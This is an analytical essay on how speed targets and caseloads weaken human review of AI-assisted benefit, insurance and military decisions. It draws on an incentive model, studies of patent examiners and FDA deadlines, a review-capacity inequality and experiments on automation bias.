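# Enforcing oversight of high-stakes AI when institutions reward speed: what research would need to establish

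## What it means to enforce a rule on AI-assisted decisions

Government agencies, insurers and armed forces use software to help decide whose benefits to stop, which medical claims to refuse and what to bomb. Many of them have a rule that a person must check the software's output before anyone acts on it. Whether someone actually checks, with enough time and authority to reject the output, depends on details the rule usually leaves open: how many cases each reviewer gets in a day, whether the computer will carry out a decision nobody has reviewed, who can grant exceptions, and what happens to a manager who lets reviewers skip the check.

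Governance enforcement means whatever makes a rule about a decision hold in practice. Practice can fall far short of the written rule. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, cites a 2023 study which found that US agencies had verifiably carried out fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that key federal AI rules required of them. Some agencies may have done the work without leaving a record, but an outsider cannot distinguish that from not doing it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a paper on who controls AI, describes this gap using a term from institutional theory, "decoupling", which means that an organisation adopts a procedure that makes it look legitimate while daily work carries on as before.

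### The systems and the decisions

A decision support system is software that proposes, ranks or scores options while a person formally decides. Other systems act alone, for example by stopping a payment or blocking an account, and a person finds out later, if at all. The laboratory behind *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, keeps its software advisory with a rule that the system may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Yet if a reviewer approves everything in the queue, the system in effect acts alone, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

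*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes a similar point about European law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which reads naturally as requiring a person somewhere in the process, but a person who rubber-stamps each output provides no oversight. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring effective oversight of high-risk systems, including software that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that an amending regulation has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027.

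A high-stakes decision is one that can kill or injure (a lethal decision) or that takes away liberty, income, care or legal status (a rights-affecting decision). For enforcement, the most important difference between the two is how much can be repaired afterwards. An agency that wrongly stops a benefit can pay the arrears, though it cannot give back a flat that the claimant lost in the meantime. An appeal or audit can therefore still help a claimant, but it comes too late for anyone killed by a strike on the wrong building, so oversight of lethal decisions depends almost entirely on checks made beforehand. The two kinds of decision can also fall under different rules. The main instructions to US federal agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, and OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) does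 not cover AI inside national security systems.

### Why speed is easier to count than judgement

Throughput is the number of decisions or outputs an institution completes in a given time. It is easy to measure because case-handling software logs every closed file. Quality is harder to measure. To check whether a reviewer judged a case well, someone competent has to judge it again, and the second judgment can also be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, acknowledges the same problem in its own data, since people assigned the labels it treats as correct and some of those labels may be mistaken.

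The rejection rate alone is a misleading measure of human oversight. A reviewer who overturns one recommendation in five might be careful, or the software might just be bad. For that reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that anyone checking on human oversight look at rejection rates, reasons for rejection and time spent, and also read actual cases.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that producing one more AI output may cost very little, while checking it requires someone's attention to that particular case. Its example is Cigna, the US health insurer, whose claim-review system reportedly let company doctors deny claims in batches at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Those doctors would rate very highly if they were judged by throughput.

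### One benefit case, from recommendation to penalty

Suppose a US federal agency pays a disability benefit to a woman who does no paid work. Software compares the benefit rolls with payroll data, finds wages under her name and recommends that the agency stop her payments. The wages belong to another woman with the same name. Anyone who opens the payroll record can see the mistake, because it shows a different date of birth.

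A person has to see the recommendation together with its evidence. Whoever configures the software can quietly undo this. For example, if the agency sends "high confidence" matches to a list for batch approval, and the software is very confident about the name, nobody will look at the date of birth. *Beyond accuracy* tested a broadly similar routing step and concluded that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on appointing good reviewers, though the study did not observe any reviewers at work.

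The reviewer needs access to the payroll record, enough time to read it, and the authority to refuse the recommendation without being penalized. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads the AI Act similarly, as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present. A manager who sets a daily quota or a finance ministry that cuts posts can take that ability away. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security official at the US Department of Agriculture, as saying of human review that "we just don't have the resources anymore". He seems to have meant review of AI agents with minimal privileges on closely monitored networks, not benefit decisions, but a benefits office can run out of staff too.

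A gate is a point that a decision cannot pass until it meets a stated condition. Here the payment system might refuse any stop order until the reviewer types in the date of birth from the payroll record. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes checking outputs after the fact from making the check a condition of acting. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) adds that institutions have long wanted independent evidence at the moment of action, not just the word of the person who wants to act.

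Gates can apply to whole systems as well as single cases. Under the OMB memo, an agency must test a "high-impact" system and assess its effects before deploying it, and must stop using the system if it does not comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Officials at the agency that wants the system apply that definition, so they decide whether there is a gate at all. *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, an article in the government technology trade publication FedScoop, reports that the Department of Health and Human Services gave the label to two of its nearly 450 AI uses, while the Department of Veterans Affairs gave it to 59 per cent of its uses. The published inventory does not show whether the health department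 misclassified any of its uses.

Federal hiring shows how hard it can be to define which decisions the rule covers. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, generally does not regard AI output as a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the underlying data and reasoning, but does when officials merely ratify the output. The distinction is sensible, but it lets an agency exempt a system from the rule by documenting that its reviewers review properly, which is what is in doubt. In the same memo, OPM urges agencies to use AI to help bring average hiring time down to 80 days.

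A bypass occurs when someone passes a gate or skips a check without authorisation. For example, the reviewer might copy the date of birth from the claimant's own file without opening the payroll record, or a supervisor might approve a hundred stops on a colleague's login. Good design makes bypasses harder, but it helps little if the supervisor who should notice them has a quota to meet.

A waiver is an authorised exception that lets a decision pass a gate without meeting the gate's condition. For example, the agency's chief AI officer might respond to a backlog in December by suspending the payroll check until spring. Waivers have legitimate uses, since a check can delay urgent help, so enforcement means allowing them only on narrow grounds, with a named person responsible, publication and an end date. OMB goes some way towards this for its own requirements. The chief AI officer must decide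 in writing, based on a risk assessment specific to the system, recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must normally publish a summary. However, one of the two permitted grounds is that the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and an office that is behind on its targets will tend to see most checks that way.

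The Department of Homeland Security has gone further, with a directive in force since September that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including the prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so some of OMB's conditions may still apply. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that any competent officer could argue around that limit.

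The record of the woman's case should exist before the payments stop, and should show what evidence the reviewer saw, who objected and who decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of records in which staff log the objection afterwards, too late to change anything. The people who decide what needs recording can also weaken the record. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) describes National Archives guidance under which federal staff need not apply retention rules to AI that they use for "personal convenience". If the reviewer asks a chatbot to summarise the woman's file and decides from the summary, one hopes that the exemption does not apply, but the reviewer may well be the person who decides whether it does.

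By now the woman has a letter. An appeal can help her if the letter tells her about the wages, somebody other than the first reviewer hears her, and that person can order the agency to restore the payments. OMB requires agencies to offer timely human review and appeals "when appropriate". After the April 2026 deadline for OMB's risk practices, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found no information about an established appeal process for either of the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses. An agency can also weaken appeals without removing the right to appeal, by writing a vague letter or letting the queue grow. Few people then appeal, which looks like satisfaction. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* gives two other explanations for a low number: people may not know the procedure, or may fear that complaining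 will count against them.

If she never appeals, probably only an audit will find her case. An auditor who reworked a sample of closed cases from the evidence would see the date of birth. The sample has to include cases that nobody complained about, and the auditor has to draw it without the agency's help. OMB asks for an independent reviewer, but that reviewer comes from inside the agency and looks at the system's impact assessment, not at individual cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge the independence of anyone in a supervising role by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension. Even an honest insider may see little. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites research on regulation which found that companies' routines can filter out the risk information that regulators are looking for.

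If the audit finds forty cases like hers, the agency has to repay those people, correct the matching software, and penalize the official who let the check lapse. The leaders who would have to order this often set the speed target themselves, so they have a reason to treat the forty cases as bad luck. The heaviest sanction in the OMB memo is that the agency must stop using the system, and the April deadline tested it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified their AI uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Veterans Affairs retired four systems or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. The sanction may have worked there, or the department may have changed the systems' status only on paper.

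### Answerability and consequences

At the end of this chain, it is easy to confuse answerability, the obligation to explain a decision, with the consequences that follow when the explanation is inadequate.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a more general work on public administration, includes both in his definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would leave out the consequences and count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens keeps them because, without the possibility of a sanction, the actor is only supplying information. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* adds that the parts can vary independently, so an institution can give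 very full explanations and never face consequences for a bad one.

The benefits agency could easily be in that position. Its reviewer can explain what happened (the software matched the wages, the procedure allowed batch approval, and the reviewer followed the procedure), but next month the software will match another pair of names. Rosenbacke and colleagues write of the official named on such a record, "if the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about military AI in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They regard responsible-AI statements as signals meant to protect a reputation, with no connection to how anyone makes decisions. They want a formal power to halt the use of research that could become a weapon.

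Consequences can include repayment, a changed procedure, or a forum blocking the decision, as well as punishment. They can also do harm if they are tied to the wrong thing. A reviewer who fears blame for every payment that turns out to be wrong will learn to stop payments. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a similar case, the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They argue for judging officials on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, whatever the outcome.

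The remaining questions are what would make each point in the woman's case hold when the institution wants files closed faster, and how much of the answer software development can supply. Software teams also work under pressure to ship quickly, and many have automated gates that block a change from going live until a second person has approved it. But a team that ships a bad change can usually restore the old version and tends to hear about the fault from its users, while the institution may never hear from the woman in the example.

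## How speed targets change what reviewers do

An office that sets its reviewers a daily quota usually still wants them to read the evidence. Whether they keep doing so depends on how the two demands compete for their effort. Economists' standard model of that competition comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which modeled employees with several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when that fear is justified, and found that a flat wage may be best for the employer even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

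### A reviewer with two kinds of effort

A simplified version of their model needs only one reviewer, who chooses how much effort to put into speed, s, and how much into care, c. The institution can count closed files, so it gives a reward b for each unit of s. This could be a bonus, a better chance of promotion or just fewer complaints from a manager. The institution can't see care and gives nothing for it, but the reviewer likes doing the job properly, and that satisfaction is worth m per unit of c. Effort also has a personal cost:

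(s² + c²)/2 + k·s·c

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last. The number k measures how much speed and care interfere with each other. If k is positive, working faster makes it harder to be careful.

The reviewer picks s and c to make b·s + m·c, minus the cost, as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either kind of effort costs exactly as much as it brings in, so

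b = s + k·c

m = c + k·s

Replacing s in the equation for m with b − k·c gives m = c + k·b − k²·c, and therefore

c = (m − k·b)/(1 − k²)

Similarly, s = (b − k·m)/(1 − k²). Both formulas hold for k between −1 and 1, as long as neither effort is negative. The table shows what happens as the reward for speed rises, with m = 1.

| Reward for speed (b) | Speed, k = 0.5 | Care, k = 0.5 | Care, k = 0 | Care, k = −0.5 |
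|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

With k = 0.5, care falls from 1 to 0.67 to 0 as the reward for speed rises. Total effort doubles and m stays at 1, so the fall isn't caused by laziness or by less concern for claimants. A manager who finds unread files and orders ethics training is trying to raise m. If the training works extremely well and raises m to 1.5, care at the highest reward recovers to 0.67. Halving that reward, with m still at 1, also brings care back to 0.67.

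Rewarding speed does not reduce care when k is zero, and it increases care when k is negative. k could be negative if the main way to get faster is to learn the case system properly, which also makes it easier to find the right record. A very small reward does no harm either. With k = 0.5, care stays at 1 for any b up to 0.5, because a reward that small is too weak to make the reviewer hurry.

The institution can also reward care directly if it can measure it. A reward r for care changes the top of the formula to m + r − k·b, so a large enough r offsets the incentive for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. They also show that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger incentives in the first. In a benefits office, a clerk paid by volume could assemble the payroll records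 while someone on a fixed salary decides the cases. That arrangement protects care only if the clerk doesn't produce more files than the other person can review carefully.

If we ignore the risk that an imprecise measure puts on the worker, their condition sets the best reward for speed at the value of speed minus k times the value of care. If care is worth twice as much to the institution as speed, and k is 0.5, the best reward is zero. Their result is starker for a home renovation that is worthless without attention to detail. If the contractor can move attention freely between detail and punctuality, and the owner can measure only punctuality, any bonus for finishing on time reduces attention to detail to zero.

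These results show how an employer should act when it receives the gains from the work. But when a benefits agency wrongly stops a payment, the claimant bears most of the loss and the agency saves money, at least until someone appeals. Careful review is then worth less to the agency than to the people it serves, and the agency may be content with a reward for speed that leaves files unread. The model therefore gives no reason to expect institutions to correct bad targets on their own.

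Several assumptions limit how well the formula applies to a real office. It treats m as fixed, although years of pressure might reduce it. It also assumes that the reward rises steadily with speed, whereas a quota typically penalizes reviewers who miss it and gives nothing extra to those who exceed it, so a reviewer who has met the quota has no reason to hurry. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider their model best suited to piece rates and commissions over short periods. The value k = 0.5 is only an illustration. If k were close to zero in practice, speed targets would hardly matter, so the argument needs evidence from working reviewers.

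### Patent examiners with less time

The US Patent Office is an unusually good place to study how time limits affect reviewers, because it cuts the time allowed per application each time it promotes an examiner. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 on the federal pay scale, but only 23.4 at GS-14. In compound tools, one of the least complex fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. The office enforces these allowances through a quota that it checks every two weeks.

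Patent law makes it easier to grant a patent wrongly than to refuse one wrongly. An application counts as patentable until the examiner finds and explains a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time is supposed to grant the patent. Granting needs almost no written justification. Refusing an invention as obvious takes especially long, because the examiner usually has to draw on several earlier publications and argue that a skilled person would have combined them.

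Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, matched more than a million applications that the patent office closed between 2002 and 2012 with staff records for about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's work at different grades, so differences between strict and lenient examiners could not produce the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so it is unlikely that promoted examiners simply received better inventions.

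Examiners granted patents more often after every promotion. By GS-14 their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than at GS-7, a large rise given an average of 68 per cent across all applications. Controlling for years of experience reduced the rise to 10.3 points. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier publications and refused fewer inventions as obvious.

Examiners might also grant more patents because they get better at recognising good inventions, or because they slack off as they become senior. Either change should happen gradually, but the grant rate jumped at promotion and eventually drifted down while the examiner stayed in the same grade. From examiners' ninth year at GS-14, their grant rate was over five percentage points lower than when they arrived there. Higher pay doesn't seem to be the cause either, because salaries also rise within a grade and the grant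 rate did not rise with them.

A more serious problem is that some promotions also reduce supervision. Examiners gain partial authority to sign off on decisions within GS-13 and full authority at GS-14, so less supervision could explain part of the increase in their grant rate at those grades. But the grant rate also rose at the lower grades, where examiners gain no such authority, for example by 3.8 points between GS-7 and GS-9.

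It is harder to show that the additional patents were bad. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. As US examiners lost time, a smaller share of the patents they granted also succeeded abroad. That is decent evidence of lower quality, although a foreign refusal doesn't prove that the US patent was invalid, and inventors who apply in all three places may not be typical. The estimates for the lower grades also depend on examiners who waited unusually long for promotion. When Frakes and Wasserman followed only examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14 during the period, the grant rate still increased by about ten percentage points.

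Promotion did not change how examiners earn bonuses or credit for their work. The study therefore tests the effect of a tighter quota, not of a larger reward for speed, which b represents in the model. The two may feel similar to the person doing the work. Frakes and Wasserman quote a junior examiner who complained about time to consultants, in a 2010 report for the office: "I'm essentially fighting for my life."

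The direction of the error probably carries over to other offices better than its size does. Hurried examiners chose the outcome that took the least work more often. Suppose software recommends stopping a payment, and a benefits reviewer can accept with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse. Under time pressure, the reviewer will presumably stop more payments. If the office required the paragraph for stopping a payment instead, time pressure would presumably lead the reviewer to stop fewer, and some people would keep money they weren't entitled to.

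### Drug approvals close to a deadline

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then allowed it to collect fees from drug companies in exchange for quicker decisions. The agency had to decide on nine out of ten drugs within a deadline of six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later cut to ten, for standard ones. If it missed this target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff.

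The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA acted. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) estimated how likely the agency was to approve a drug in each month of review if it had not already done so. For priority drugs, which had a six-month limit, that likelihood was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, although the fall after the tenth month was small enough to be due to chance.

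Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might put the deadline first. A missed deadline is visible to everyone and quickly brings a financial penalty, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to emerge. The model has the same imbalance, but here the pressure falls on a whole agency.

There is dispute over whether the approvals just before a deadline were worse. Carpenter and two co-authors first reported a link in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, finding that 14 per cent of drugs approved near the deadline later had a severe safety problem, against 3 per cent of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black-box" warning, a prominent label about a serious risk. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

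KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes the correction that followed that July. The new figures were 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 per cent of the 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, and said that the FDA had also missed "a whole bunch". The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. The percentages amount to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so misclassifying a few drugs can change the result a lot.

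The two sides do not seem to have agreed on which drugs were approved close to a deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but in Carpenter's corrected figures only 28 per cent of the drugs are in that group.

The FDA also had a more basic objection. CTV News quoted Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, as saying that "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready", and that the agency could always refuse. This is a good point, since the deadline requires only a decision, which can be a refusal. Carpenter and colleagues accept that refusing a drug before the deadline often hands the work back to the company, with less risk to the FDA's reputation. If staff refused every drug they had doubts about, the hurried approvals would be no more dangerous than the rest. But some staff may approve drugs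 despite their doubts, or settle the main question properly and rush the warnings on the label. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that rushed labels are the problem, partly because of data on the FDA's advisory committees.

Their 2012 paper covered 337 drugs and accounted for the disease each drug treats, its novelty and the company's experience. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious factors that could otherwise explain the link. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both teams included someone who had already taken a position.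 Carpenter was defending his own earlier finding, and Nardinelli had argued the FDA's side in 2008 as an agency economist.

One plausible confounder is the difficulty of the drug. Reviewers may approve a drug with clean trial results early and spend until the deadline on a doubtful one. Those doubts would then explain both the approval near the deadline and the later safety problems. But the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which were probably difficult too. A null result from a few hundred drugs with very few withdrawals can't show that the deadlines were harmless.

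The patent study deserves more weight than the drug studies because it covers a million decisions, follows the same people over time, and doesn't depend on how anyone classified a dozen cases. The drug studies show that an agency will rearrange its work around a deadline, but they only give reason to suspect that quality suffered.

### What delay costs

Speed targets exist because slow decisions hurt people too. Before the 1992 law, critics of the FDA mostly complained about how long it took to approve drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. When a drug works, patients who get it 14 months sooner may live longer or suffer less. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argues that strict standards can deprive patients of helpful treatments and lead to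 fewer new drugs. Carpenter and colleagues allow that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, even if they made some approvals less safe.

A long wait doesn't imply a careful review. An applicant can wait several years for a final decision on a patent, but the examiner spends an average of nineteen hours on the application. An office with a backlog could cut the wait considerably by hiring more examiners, without reducing the time spent on each application. Long waits can also make the review worse. By the time someone opens a two-year-old benefits case, the employer may have lost the payroll records and the claimant may have moved.

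The FDA sped up its drug reviews partly by spending more. Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety*, points out that user fees expanded the agency's resources while review times fell. The FDA's record may therefore be too optimistic a guide to a benefits office that imposes a quota while cutting staff.

Some time limits have no effect. Carpenter and colleagues imagine a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes grading a paper when they already spend only 15. The patent results matter partly because they show that examiners did not have this kind of slack.

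It also matters whom the delay harms. In the disability case from the previous section, the woman's payments continue while a reviewer checks the match, so only the agency loses money if the check is slower. Once the agency stops the payments, she has no income while she waits for an appeal. A deadline for deciding appeals would probably help her, provided the person hearing the appeal still had time to read the file, but a quota for processing payment stops would not. Longer waits also harm people applying for a benefit for the first time, and in war a delay can lead to the deaths of soldiers or civilians.

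A speed target does the least harm when it shortens the time a file waits in a queue without shortening the time a reviewer spends reading it. But a target for total days or closed files rewards both reductions equally. Managers can shorten the queue by asking for more staff, which they may not get, or by asking existing staff to read less.

### From patents and drugs to AI-assisted decisions

The people in these studies were not checking a machine's recommendation. Patent examiners search for evidence and build their own case, whereas a reviewer using a decision support system starts with an answer. Starting with an answer could make hurry less harmful. If the software shows the date of birth from the payroll record beside the one the claimant gave, a reviewer can compare them carefully in a few seconds. But it could also make hurry more harmful, because the reviewer always has a plausible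 answer to accept. Neither the patent study nor the drug studies can show which effect is larger.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) extends the patent result to the review of AI output and argues that reviewers become more lenient and less reliable as they get less time for each item. Naito describes the underlying constraint on review capacity as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument also applies only to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents or court filings. A benefits agency that runs matching software on its own records decides how many cases to flag, so it seems to fall outside Naito's conditions.

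The time scales also differ greatly. Frakes and Wasserman studied what happens when an allowance of 45 hours shrinks to 23. The 1.2 seconds per claim reported at Cigna leaves no time for careful review, and a result about halving the hours can't show where between those extremes review stops working.

Good outcome measures for disability claims would also be hard to find. Frakes and Wasserman compared US patent decisions with those of two foreign offices, and Carpenter and colleagues counted the drugs that later caused problems. But no foreign agency decides the same disability claims, and the number of appeals is a poor substitute.

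Case-completion quotas for US immigration judges would be a closer comparison in one respect, because those judges decide whether a person may stay in the country. A rise in deportation orders after a quota took effect would not be enough to show that the quota caused it, because the law, the judges and the mix of cases can change at the same time. A convincing study would compare judges who had to speed up to meet the quota with judges who already worked fast enough, on similar cases, and would need an independent way to tell whether the decisions were right. It would still be a study of judges reaching their own decisions, without software proposing the answer.

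Finally, neither the patent study nor the drug studies varied the reward for speed while keeping the workload the same. An agency that responded to this evidence by abolishing its bonus for closed files might change very little if each reviewer still had 200 cases to finish by the end of the day.

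## What happens when cases outrun the time to review them

A reviewer with 200 cases to finish by the end of the day has too little time for each one, with or without a bonus for speed. Naito expresses the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

Review capacity, C, is the total reviewer time available in a given period. If V cases need review in that period and each takes time L to check at the depth the institution requires, the reviews need V × L of reviewer time. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to leave some cases unread or read each one less thoroughly.

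Suppose a benefits reviewer works 480 minutes a day and needs 20 minutes to check a case carefully. The reviewer can carefully check 20 cases a day in 400 minutes. The agency then matches its records against more databases and sends the reviewer 100 cases a day. Checking them all carefully would take 2,000 minutes, but the reviewer has only 4.8 minutes for each. The agency has also improved its software, so a smaller share of the recommendations are wrong.

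| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day (V) | 20 | 100 |
| Minutes available for each check | 20 | 4.8 |
| Share of AI recommendations that are wrong (p) | 5% | 2% |
| Share of those errors the reviewer catches (d) | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught a day, V·p·d | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Errors missed a day, V·p·(1 − d) | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Missed errors rise from one to six per five-day week, although the AI has become much more accurate. The reviewer still catches 0.8 errors a day, so a manager who tracked caught errors would see no change. Naito points out that institutions respond only to the errors they observe.

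The total number of missed errors is the better measure of harm, because the software created the 80 extra cases by flagging people whom the agency would otherwise have left alone. If someone had to decide all 100 cases anyway, the agency could fairly reply that the risk in each case had barely moved, from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

Much of the increase comes from the fall in detection, and I have seen no measurement of that fall for benefits reviewers.

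If detection stayed at 80 per cent, missed errors would rise only to 0.4 a day. The reviewer could also read 24 cases properly and approve the other 76 unread, but on these numbers that would miss about 1.6 errors a day, more than skimming everything. If the agency held the 76 cases back until someone had time for them, the reviewer would miss only about 0.1 errors a day, but the queue would grow by 76 cases a day. Naito favours this last option, with a fixed cap on review time and unfinished work carried over, because people can see a queue and argue about it.

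AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation, READY, in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review for 39.2 per cent of its work and the other for 29.6 per cent. At 100 cases a day and 20 minutes per check, that review would take 784 and 592 minutes respectively, so neither would fit into the reviewer's day. A benefits office would presumably also want reliability far above 76 per cent.

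### Why hiring may only postpone the overload

The obvious remedy is to hire more reviewers. Naito argues that this fails eventually if the load, V × L, grows by a constant percentage each year while hiring adds a constant number of people. Let g be the yearly growth rate of the load, s the ratio of capacity to load at the start, and a the yearly hiring as a fraction of the original staff. Overload begins after t years, when

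(1 + g)^t = s(1 + a·t)

If the caseload grows by a fixed percentage each year and review capacity grows only by a fixed amount, the caseload will eventually exceed capacity. An office that starts with twice the capacity it needs, and whose load grows by 30 per cent a year, runs out of capacity after 2.6 years without hiring. If it adds a tenth of its original staff every year, it lasts 3.9 years. Cutting the growth rate to 15 per cent would help more than that hiring, since the office would last about five years with no new staff. Naito calculates that, with 30 per cent growth and no hiring, even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load delays the shortfall by only 11.4 years.

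The result doesn't hold if the workforce can grow by the same percentage as the load, or if the time per case keeps falling. Naito treats better tools for reviewers as a one-off gain, and argues that someone accountable must check any AI that does the checking. That seems right for a tool that delivers a verdict, but less so for one that puts two dates of birth side by side. Naito's simulations assume that the time per case grows by 10 to 40 per cent a year, or stays level in one variant, but Naito acknowledges having no direct evidence on this growth. Simulated institutions that relied only on hiring and training typically ran out of capacity in the fifth year, but this follows from the assumptions and is not a forecast. Until the inequality is calibrated, it can't be used to work out a safe caseload.

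### When the institution chooses its own caseload

A patent office can't control how many applications it receives. One of Naito's examples is the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

A benefits agency that searches its own records chooses which databases to compare and how close a match must be before the software recommends a stop. Likewise, an army chooses how many possible targets to ask its software for. The capacity condition still applies to both, but they can meet it by reducing V. An agency that flags only the strongest matches will miss some improper payments. Still, an agency that flags 100 cases a day when its reviewer can properly check 24 has chosen to leave most of them without a proper check.

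Institutions can't fully control how many cases they get. First-time benefit applications, insurance claims and appeals come from outside, and the people who write them can use AI too. In war, the enemy partly determines how many decisions an army has to make in an hour.

Institutions can also manipulate L. An agency could satisfy the inequality on paper by declaring that a proper check takes four minutes. Naito suggests setting the limit from operating records instead. The agency would plot each day's workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, and keep the workload below the point where errors start to rise. This is sensible, but someone has to find the missed errors first, and an office that rewards speed has little reason to look for them.

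### Errors that reviewers miss with time to spare

Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good check, because even people who aren't rushed can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could inspect the code, test it or question the agent before moving on. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

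Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap is probably time spent repairing the code, so five more minutes might not have helped those who missed the defect. How much people typed or moved the cursor did not predict success, but those who found the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. For a benefits office, this suggests that neither a log of clicks nor a signed statement of confidence is good evidence that a reviewer checked the case.

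The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it fits the earlier interviews, in which participants said a failure had jolted them into paying attention.

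A better interface can make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A manager who saw only the time saved might raise reviewers' case quotas.

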